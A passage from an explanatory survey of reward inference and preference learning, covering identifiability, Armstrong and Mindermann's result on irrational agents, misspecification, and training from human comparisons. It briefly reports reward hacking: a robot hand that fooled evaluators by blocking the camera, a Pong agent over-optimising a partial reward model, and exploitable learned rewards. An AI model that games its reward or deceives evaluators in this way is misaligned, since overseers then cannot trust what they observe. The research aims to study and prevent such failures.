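In the formula, d/n is 0.001 with ten features and 10,000 trips. With 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, it is more than 3, and the formula no longer guarantees anything. The Google team addressed this by penalising every edge parameter that differs from zero, so an edge keeps its own correction only where the trip data strongly support one. This is equivalent to assuming that the ordinary features explain most roads and that exceptions are rare.

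Assumptions of this kind can help with identifiability as well as estimation error. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that act for a known number of steps and whose reward may change from step to step. The ambiguity is greatest when every step has its own reward, because the analyst can then choose a new potential for each step. They consider two ways to limit this ambiguity.

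One approach is to assume that the reward seldom changes and look for the explanation with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step, extending each constant reward over as many steps as it can explain before marking a switch and starting another. They prove that it finds the true minimum in polynomial time, although searches for the sparsest solution are usually intractable. Assuming a constant reward helps because behaviour changes as the end approaches even when the reward does not. If the Madison depot had planned to scrap a bus on a known date, Zurcher would have grown less and less willing to give it a new engine, and one cost curve would have had to account for his decisions at every distance from that date, which rules out most potentials.

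The second assumption is that the reward at every step is a mixture of a few underlying features, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. Finding the smallest number of features means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard to do exactly, so the method uses a convex approximation.

Neither assumption comes from the behaviour. If an agent's preferences drift a little every day, the reward with the fewest switches will still reproduce everything the agent did, but it may not be the reward the agent had.

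## An agent whose rationality is unknown

Rust could infer engine costs from Zurcher's decisions because he assumed that Zurcher chose well. Most people sometimes put things off, misjudge odds and buy things they later regret. An analyst who allows for such mistakes must use a person's behaviour to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the analyst cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when several theories fit the data, doesn't help.

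### A hand of poker

In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold, only a pair of tens would beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, or she can call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. Suppose calling gains her $100 if she has the better hand and costs her $100 if she doesn't, while folding counts as zero.

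Alice calls, and two accounts of her goals and beliefs would explain it. She may want money and judge the odds from the cards, in which case she expects to gain $99.80. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. If his confidence has made her 80% sure that he holds the tens, she expects to lose $60 by calling, which is what she wants.

Suppose an AI assistant can see that Bob is bluffing with a pair of nines, and has to choose for Alice. It should call if she wants money and fold if she wants Bob to win. Tossing a coin would lose half of what is at stake on average, whichever she wants, and any other strategy would do worse for one of the two goals.

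### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between an agent's wants and its actions a *planner*. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

Any reward function fits the observed policy π when paired with a planner that returns π regardless of the reward. Observing π therefore rules out no reward function. Three planner-reward pairs that fit π are especially easy to construct.

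| Agent | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, with a tailored reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 for every action | Follow π, whatever the reward |
| Perfectly perverse | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The perverse agent is an instance of a general trick. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If the true pair is (p, R), then

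$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and the mirror image of the truth fits equally well. If Alice is a shrewd player who wants money, she behaves exactly like someone who wants to lose money and gets every decision wrong.

This ambiguity is worse than potential shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies in the environment where the analyst observed them, whereas R and −R rank all policies in opposite orders. More varied observations don't help either, because the shrewd player, who maximizes R, and her mirror image, who minimizes −R, make the same choice in every situation. By contrast, more varied observations could show whether Alice called because she wanted money or because she wanted Bob to win. If she could see Bob's cards and had the better hand, she would call in the first case and fold in the second.

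A wrong guess can be expensive. Let V(π, R) be the expected return of a policy π under R, and let its regret be the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. For any policy that an assistant might follow, the regrets under R and −R add up to

$$\big[\max V - V(\pi, R)\big] + \big[V(\pi, R) - \min V\big] = \max V - \min V,$$

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies under R. The assistant's regret is therefore at least half of this range under one of the two rewards. Choosing the R with the widest range gives the *no-free-lunch* result that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues: whatever the assistant does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

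A blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the problem to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories give the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative probability, and in physics the choice between them hardly matters. Two accounts of a person can also always predict the same behaviour, but if they assign the person different rewards, a machine built to maximise one reward will act very differently from a machine built to maximise the other. A comment on the post gives the example of heroin. People who try it go on to seek it, so an AI might infer that everybody wants heroin and that those who abstain are making a mistake.

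### Why simplicity does not settle it

A physicist would reject the angels because they complicate the theory and explain nothing extra. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference for simplicity could pick out the true planner and reward. They count a planner-reward pair as simpler if it has a lower *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair in a chosen programming language.

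A program that outputs any fitting pair needs only a little more code to output π, because it just has to apply p to R. Conversely, a program that outputs π needs only a little more code to output one of the pairs in the table, for example by attaching a reward of zero. If c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of these additions,

$$K(\text{pair in the table}) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(\text{any fitting pair}) + c_1 + c_2.$$

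So the true pair can be simpler than the three degenerate ones by at most a small constant. It is also about as simple as its mirror image, which differs from it only by two minus signs.

The argument depends on the language, because the constants are small only if the language has short expressions for steps such as applying a function, negating a number or finding a maximum. A language in which a single character stands for the true pair would make that pair the simplest, but its designer would have to know the pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

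The constants can matter even when they are small enough for two pairs' complexities to be called "comparable". Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a gap of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. A few bits could therefore favour either the true pair or its mirror image, depending on the language. But if the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, a few bits would not make it more probable than they are.

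Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer. Their main evidence is that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, between individuals, and even with the order of the questions. A sensible account of Alice would have to take a position on all of this, and her behaviour doesn't determine which position is right. Even if the conjecture is false, the degenerate pairs are still close to the simplest, so simplicity alone gives at best weak grounds for choosing the true pair. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't change the result. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them.

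### What could break the tie

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a machine given a small set of them could infer the rest from data. The assumption that nobody gets everything exactly wrong, for example, would exclude Alice's mirror image. An assumption that separates ordinary mistakes from ordinary preferences is much harder to write. Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, objects that treating people as having preferences and making mistakes gives no guidance on how to separate the good part of their decisions from the bad.

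Another reply is that psychologists already know a lot about human mistakes. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning. Their method assumes that the list of biases is complete enough and that everything on it is a bias. Someone who eats a second slice of cake may have given in to temptation or may just like cake. The method also requires an estimate of how strong each bias is, which may vary from case to case. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

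An analyst could instead measure people's mistakes on tasks where the goal is known, then correct for them elsewhere. Rohin Shah described a project to learn people's goals and shortcomings together, since nobody knows the shortcomings well enough to program them in (Filan, 2020). *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's two algorithms. The first trains a neural network to imitate the planner, using policies paired with known rewards, and then searches for the reward that best explains a new policy. It assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in the new tasks as in those with known rewards. The second has no known rewards and assumes instead that people are close to optimal.

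The last reply is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann write two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. A reader of the code can tell which Alice wants money, but only by assuming that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nothing in a brain has such labels.

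### When the assumed choice rule is slightly wrong

Few analysts consider that a person might be perfectly perverse. Most use one of the standard choice rules, so the practical question is how wrong the rule can be before the inferred reward is misleading. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this exactly for three rules, assuming unlimited data. Under the first, people always act optimally. The second is the Boltzmann choice rule applied to long-run values, calculated as if the person will act optimally from the next step on. The third is the maximum-entropy rule that fits both Zurcher and the taxi drivers, with long-run values that also account for randomness in the person's later choices.

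| Assumed rule | When the learner still finds the right optimal policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Under no deviation | Never, even if the rule is right |
| Boltzmann | If people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description known | If only the weight on entropy is wrong |

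The Boltzmann rule therefore tolerates many random mistakes, but it fails when the most common action isn't the best one. If someone usually stays up too late and regrets it, the learner infers that this person wants to stay up late.

None of the three rules tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of what actions lead to. Potential shaping explains the problem with discounting. Suppose that the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.90 when the true one is 0.91. The analyst may then end up with the true reward shaped by any potential h at 0.90. To a machine that plans with 0.91, the shaping no longer cancels:

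$$0.90\,h(s') - h(s) = \big[0.91\,h(s') - h(s)\big] - 0.01\,h(s').$$

The bracketed part is harmless, but the last term remains. If h is 1,000 in some states and zero in others, that term changes the reward by 10 per step, enough to outweigh a true reward of 1.

The 2022 paper classifies an inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so it treats small errors the same as large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics can produce a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common. An arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can push the distance arbitrarily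 close to 1. This applies to every rule under which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy rules.

Some of these worst cases are less alarming than they sound. An agent that barely cares about the outcome acts almost at random, so reversing its reward hardly changes what it does. The scale doesn't measure the strength of preferences, so it counts this reversal as a maximal error even though the agent has little to lose. Limits on the possible rewards can also remove the worst cases. For instance, Rust's assumptions about replacement costs rule out a large potential, though a wrong discount factor could still change his estimates greatly. It is hard to choose limits that don't exclude the true reward.

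Wrong models of people also cause serious errors in experiments. Schwarzer and colleagues report that Shah, Chan and their co-workers tried various wrong models and sometimes inferred very wrong rewards. In Schwarzer and colleagues' own simulations, a robot hand demonstrated a task by reaching for a point some distance from the goal. As this distance grew, the performance of three methods that assume demonstrations are correct fell to zero.

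### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* makes no assumption about how people choose. It needs a set of training tasks in which demonstrations come with known rewards, and trains a neural network to predict the reward of any state s from a set of demonstrations τ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat r_\theta(s, \tau) - r(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

Because the training rewards are known, the network can learn that a certain demonstrator always reaches to the wrong side. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the predictions converge to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the demonstrations. The proof assumes that new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training set, that the network is flexible enough, and that the training states cover everywhere the robot might go.

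The team tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the hand scored 1 at the goal and 0 at its starting distance from it. In the hardest test, the demonstrator drew a circle around a point on the wrong side of the table. With 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, the method scored 0.930, compared with 0.957 for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard IRL method that took the demonstrations at face value scored −1.58, meaning the hand was on average about 2.6 times as far from the goal as when it started.

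| Training data, hardest demonstrations | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.495 | 0.018 |
| 320 tasks, 1,000 labelled states each | 0.866 | 0.768 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.930 | 0.784 |

The demonstrators were programs, and the experimenters could compute the true reward of any state. With human demonstrators, someone would have to label states with their rewards. When the labelled states left out some that the robot might visit, the network sometimes learned a reward that the robot could exploit.

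*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts without any known rewards. Its method assumes the agent follows one of the three choice rules, so it allows random mistakes but not unknown biases. Many rewards still fit the behaviour, and the method takes their average, or *centroid*. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the policy that does best under the centroid also does best on average across all those rewards.

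The average depends on which rewards are included. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any observations. Lazzati and Metelli chose a different set, in which every policy has the same weight, and found short formulas for its average, the centroid. Under the maximum-entropy rule, the centroid is log π(a|s). For an optimal demonstrator, the centroid is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for any other, in the states the demonstrator visits.

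The second formula is the tailored reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's table. Without other information, averaging over the possible goals amounts to imitation, so the centroid rewards the demonstrator's bad habits too. Lazzati and Metelli's illustrations on a 10 × 10 grid show this imitation. When they reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right, the new policy repeated the demonstrated actions wherever possible. The method does need little data. If a demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state and visits 100 states, each of which appears in at least a tenth of the recordings, 76 recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

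In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replaced the choice rule with a limit on how badly each demonstrator performs. Let dₖ(s, a) be the share of time, discounted as usual, that demonstrator k spends taking action a in state s. The return is then proportional to r·dₖ, the sum of r(s, a)dₖ(s, a) over all states and actions. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator comes within a declared distance εₖ of the best possible return:

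$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can shrink to rewards under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. This result requires that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task and that the declared limits are nearly exact.

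The limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A tight limit rules out the perverse reading, because a perverse agent earns as little of its own reward as possible. It doesn't rule out the indifferent reading, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. To exclude constant rewards, Kim and colleagues assume that a baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators' and choose the feasible reward that makes the gap between them largest.

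The method was tested on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. Error was measured as the gap, under the inferred reward, between the best possible return and the return of the truly optimal policy. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and at each shortcut 19 of the 20 did the wrong thing.

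A second test trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to calculator tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool properly and made dummy calls to the others. The trained model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

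In practice, nobody may know the right limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. That check requires knowing what good performance is on at least some tasks, and this cannot be learned from behaviour alone.

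## Simulated robots taught by comparing short video clips

Nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot, and a reward function for one is hard to write, but most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used only that ability to train simulated robots, by having a person watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one.

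Earlier researchers had used human ratings directly as the reward. That works only for simple tasks, because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to rate. Christiano and colleagues instead fitted a reward model to a small number of human comparisons and used it to score everything else, so people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

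### The 2017 experiment

Three processes ran at the same time. A standard learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn more of the reward predicted by a reward model. Software cut clips of one to two seconds from the resulting behaviour and showed them in pairs to a person, who could choose one, call a tie or click "can't tell". The team kept refitting the reward model to these answers. As the policy improved, it produced new kinds of behaviour to compare.

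Let r̂(A) be the predicted reward summed over clip A. The Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two clips into a probability, to which the team added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people slip even when the difference is obvious:

$$\hat P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{0.9}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B))\big)} + 0.05.$$

The reward model minimises the loss

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \text{ over } B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \text{ over } A)\Big],$$

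where μ_A is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and ½ for a tie, and μ_B is 1 − μ_A. The team discarded pairs marked "can't tell".

If the model scores clip A higher than clip B by 1, it gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708 that the person chooses A. If the person does choose A, the loss is −log 0.708, or 0.35. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.292, or 1.23, and at that point it rises by 0.61 per unit of gap. A gradient step of size 0.5 then reduces the gap from 1 to 0.70 and the loss to 1.05. In practice the gap comes from a neural network, so the step also changes the scores of other clips that resemble A or B.

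The allowance for random answers matters most when the model is confident. If the model predicts a gap of 6 in favor of clip A and the person chooses B, the slope of the loss is 0.04 with the allowance and 1.00 without it. A slip on an obvious pair therefore barely changes the reward model, but the same is true of an honest answer that contradicts a confident prediction.

The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. A car in the Atari game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers gave the feedback for all three tasks themselves.

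The team also tested tasks with a known reward, which it hid from the agent and used to measure performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary training on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, except on a four-legged robot called Ant. There, people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer an upright robot. Each human result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

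Atari games were harder. Contractors answered 5,500 questions per game, at three to five seconds each. Five thousand answers would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. In most games the human answers worked about as well as the program's, or slightly worse. In Enduro, human answers led to better play than training on the true reward, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even with the program's perfect answers, the agent never played as well as it did with ordinary training.

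When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the objective from the early clips, and the policy over-optimised that part. New comparisons can correct this only if the person making them sees what is going wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object because it had moved between the object and the camera. The team addressed this by adding visual cues to the scene.

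### Choosing the next question

The reward model can already predict the answer for many random pairs of clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and asked about those on which the three predictions varied most. This made the results worse on some tasks, possibly because networks trained on nearly the same answers can share a mistake. When they do, their predictions agree, and the question that would expose the mistake is never asked.

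A more principled method picks the pair whose answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the expected reduction, or *information gain*, as

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big].$$

Q is the pair of clips, q is the person's answer, and ω is the unknown reward. H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the rewards they might have.

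The second term keeps the robot from asking useless questions. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a popular older rule, *volume removal*, gives a pair of identical clips the highest possible score. The information gain from that pair is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If two reward hypotheses are equally likely, and one gives clip A a 95% chance of being chosen while the other gives it 5%, the information gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

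Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement also avoids identical clips, since every model gives them 50%. But it can still rank questions wrongly. Suppose two equally credible models give clip A a 30% and a 70% chance of being preferred in one pair, and a 1% and a 39% chance in another. The variance is greater in the first pair, but the expected information about which model is right is greater in the second, at 0.20 bits rather than 0.12, because a nearly certain prediction is easier to refute.

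*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a user study in which each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. The robot learned faster from the questions chosen by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty for asking from each question's information gain, and stopping when the result is negative for every question.

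Information gain depends on the robot's starting beliefs, and if those come from careless demonstrations, the robot may be confident about something the teacher never meant to teach. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. In one example, a teacher shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully avoiding a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. The robot first sorts the task's features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It then keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what the demonstrations implied about the person, and assumes that a nearby apple doesn't matter. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the person, so information gain selects pairs that differ in how close the mug comes to them.

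The team tested this on a simulated arm in two scenes, with one or two neglected features. Averaged over 20 combinations, trajectories chosen using the learned reward scored 13.0% higher than with standard active learning after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. In a study with 12 people, correcting the starting beliefs helped, as did telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the experimenters specified which features were neglected in that study. In simulation, the robot had to infer this, and mistaking a well-taught feature for a neglected one hurt its early performance.

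Directing people's attention also has a drawback. If people consider only the distance to the person when they answer, the robot can't learn from their answers how to trade that distance off against the distance to the laptop. With one neglected feature, the simulated robots that gave such explanations improved quickly and then got worse.

### Simulated teachers and their mistakes

Testing an algorithm properly takes more training runs than human volunteers can handle, so researchers usually write a program that answers in their place using the true reward. Early tests used a program that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added five imperfect programs.

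| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Boltzmann choice rule with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, then reverses the answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a minimum reward |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the rewards are nearly equal |
| Short-sighted | Multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step before the clip's end |

On four robot tasks, the random and mistaken teachers often seriously hurt performance. Skipped comparisons and ties did much less harm, and on a walking four-legged robot they even worked better than perfect answers. Presumably this is because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner between two nearly equal clips, and training then pushes their scores apart.

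A leading method for handling wrong answers is *RIME* (2024), which ignores answers that are improbable under the current reward model and reverses the most improbable ones. This suits a teacher who makes mistakes at random, but people are more likely to err when two clips look alike or an important detail is hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, January 2026) tested RIME on mistakes that depend on the content of the clips. These are RIME's average scores on a simulated running robot.

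| Pairs with wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in joint forces | 642 | 594 | 440 | 114 |
| Pairs the reward model scores as nearly equal | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Pairs that also show similar movements | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

Across three robots and eight kinds of content-dependent mistake, RIME did worse than it did with random mistakes in 20 of 24 comparisons when 10% of the answers were wrong. Each score averages only five runs that varied widely, so many of the individual differences could be chance. One exception to the pattern was a two-legged walker with 30% of the answers wrong, where RIME scored 498 when the mistakes fell on nearly equal pairs and 363 when they were random.

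The loss function explains why such mistakes are hard to detect. Leaving out the allowance for random answers, a predicted gap of 4 gives a wrong answer a loss of 4.0 and a correct one 0.02, so the mistake is easy to spot. With a gap of 0.2, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60, too close for any threshold to separate mistakes from correct answers. These mistakes would do little harm if the clips really were equally good. But the model may score two clips alike only because it hasn't yet learned what distinguishes them, and that is when a correct answer would help it most.

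Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no filter. RIME did not come first in 94% of the settings on the running robot, 63% on the walker and 56% on a four-legged robot. They take this as evidence that explicit denoising can do worse than no denoising. The evidence is strong only for the running robot, because if all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time.

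Mistakes that depend on content can also do less harm than random ones. When a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared images of a pole balanced on a cart, 45.8% of its answers were wrong. Training on those answers still taught the simulated cart to balance the pole fairly well, with a score of −201, compared with −2,237 for random mistakes at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images that looked almost the same. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal, its answers were about as inaccurate and the robot failed. It is therefore hard to judge a teacher by its overall error rate without also knowing which pairs it gets wrong.

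### Coincidences, and what stated reasons add

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when every answer is correct. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while the clips differ in many ways. A feature unrelated to the task, such as which clip has the brighter background, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten out of ten answers. If the reward model can detect a thousand independent features like this, on average about one will match all ten answers by chance. With 20 comparisons, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

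More comparisons don't help if the coincidence comes from how the clips were made. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues deliberately built such a case in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (March 2026). A robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task. The team then swapped the colours and checked how often the reward model still preferred the correct clip.

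| Training data | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, predicting the reason as an extra exercise | 62% | 80% |
| Both tasks, using the reason to split the reward | 82% | 94% |

Before the swap, every model scored at least 94%, so a test on ordinary held-out comparisons would not have revealed the problem. With camera images as input, the accuracy of the model trained on one task fell from 83% to 17% on picking, so it mostly followed colour.

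The method in the last row pairs each answer with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and a trainable network turns the clip into a vector φ. The part of φ that points along ψ is

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

Training requires this part to account for the person's choice, and penalises any difference between the rewards that the remainder gives the two clips. The same reason applies to both tasks, and only size predicts the answers in both. If the larger cube had always been red, the network could presumably have learned to represent redness along ψ, and the reason would have helped much less.

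When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, picking accuracy after the swap was still 78%. With 2,000 comparisons per task and a reason for each, it rose to 91%, while the methods in the table's second and third rows improved only slightly with more data. A program generated the reasons, and they were always true. The team did not test reasons that were wrong, though people sometimes misreport why they chose something.

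### Users who want different things

So far, everyone giving answers has had the same objective. Suppose instead that 60% of users always prefer a fast walking robot and 40% always prefer a steady one. A single reward function fitted to their pooled answers favours speed by 0.41, as if everyone had the same mild preference, and a policy trained to maximise it would walk fast. Because a divided population and one with a shared mild preference fit the pooled answers equally well, distinguishing them requires a record of who gave which answer.

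Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use that record to sort users into a few groups, each with its own reward model and policy. Their example of why a company might want only a few policies is the medical exoskeleton, a regulated device in the United States whose software needs validation. Users in this system rate single clips as good or bad. The method alternates between two steps. It assigns each user to the reward model that best explains that user's ratings, and it refits each reward model mainly to the ratings of its own users. With equal starting odds, the probability that user i belongs to group k is

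$$P(k \mid \text{ratings of } i) \propto \prod_{m} P(y_{im} \mid \text{model } k),$$

where y_im is the user's m-th rating. Fifty ratings are very few for learning a reward function but often enough for choosing between two. If one model gives each rating a probability of 0.60 and the other gives it 0.55, the odds after 50 ratings are about 78 to 1.

The team tested the method with 30 simulated users, who rated 50 or 100 clips each and differed in how they weighed qualities such as stability and energy use. Without noise, three or five group policies satisfied users more than one shared policy or 30 individual ones in all four environments, both on average and among the worst-off 30%. The advantage largely remained when mistakes modelled on Lee and colleagues' teachers changed 16% or 28% of the ratings.

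*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons from 100 crowd workers to train a reward model that contains four sub-models and weights them differently for each clip. On six simulated movement tasks, robots trained with this model scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for a similar design with one sub-model and 67.3 for a version of RIME. With only ten workers, the advantage over the single sub-model was negligible. It also disappeared on some tasks where people mostly agree on what counts as success. For example, robots trained with one sub-model succeeded at opening a door 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.7% for those trained with four.

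The weights in this mixture depend on the clip, not on who is judging it, so the model makes the same prediction for two workers who disagree about the same pair. It can learn that people value balance in one kind of movement and speed in another, but it still trains one robot for everyone, including the 40% who wanted it to walk steadily.

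## How far a language model can be optimised on a fixed number of comparisons

Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as their robots improved, because a reward model fitted only to early clips led the Pong agent to learn unintended behaviour. Developers of a language model may have only one batch of comparisons, and must decide how far to optimise the language model against a reward model fitted to that batch. Here the policy is the language model, the state is a user's prompt and the action is a whole response.

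They can optimise in two ways. *Best-of-N* sampling leaves the model as it is, draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved the responses from those of the starting model π₀ by the *KL divergence*:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

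where x is the prompt and y the response. For best-of-N they use the formula log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 8.0 for N = 8,192.

### A large model in place of people

Detecting over-optimisation requires knowing the true reward at every stage, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

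Using a gold model to label the comparisons captures the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from but, as Gao and colleagues point out, not the gap between the labels and what people want. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A person fooled by it gives a wrong label, whereas the gold model is right by definition. The gold model and the proxies are also both language models and may make the same mistakes, so a proxy could look more reliable in this setup than it would with human labels. The labels contained no noise, because they always favoured the response that the gold model scored higher.

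As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √K, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

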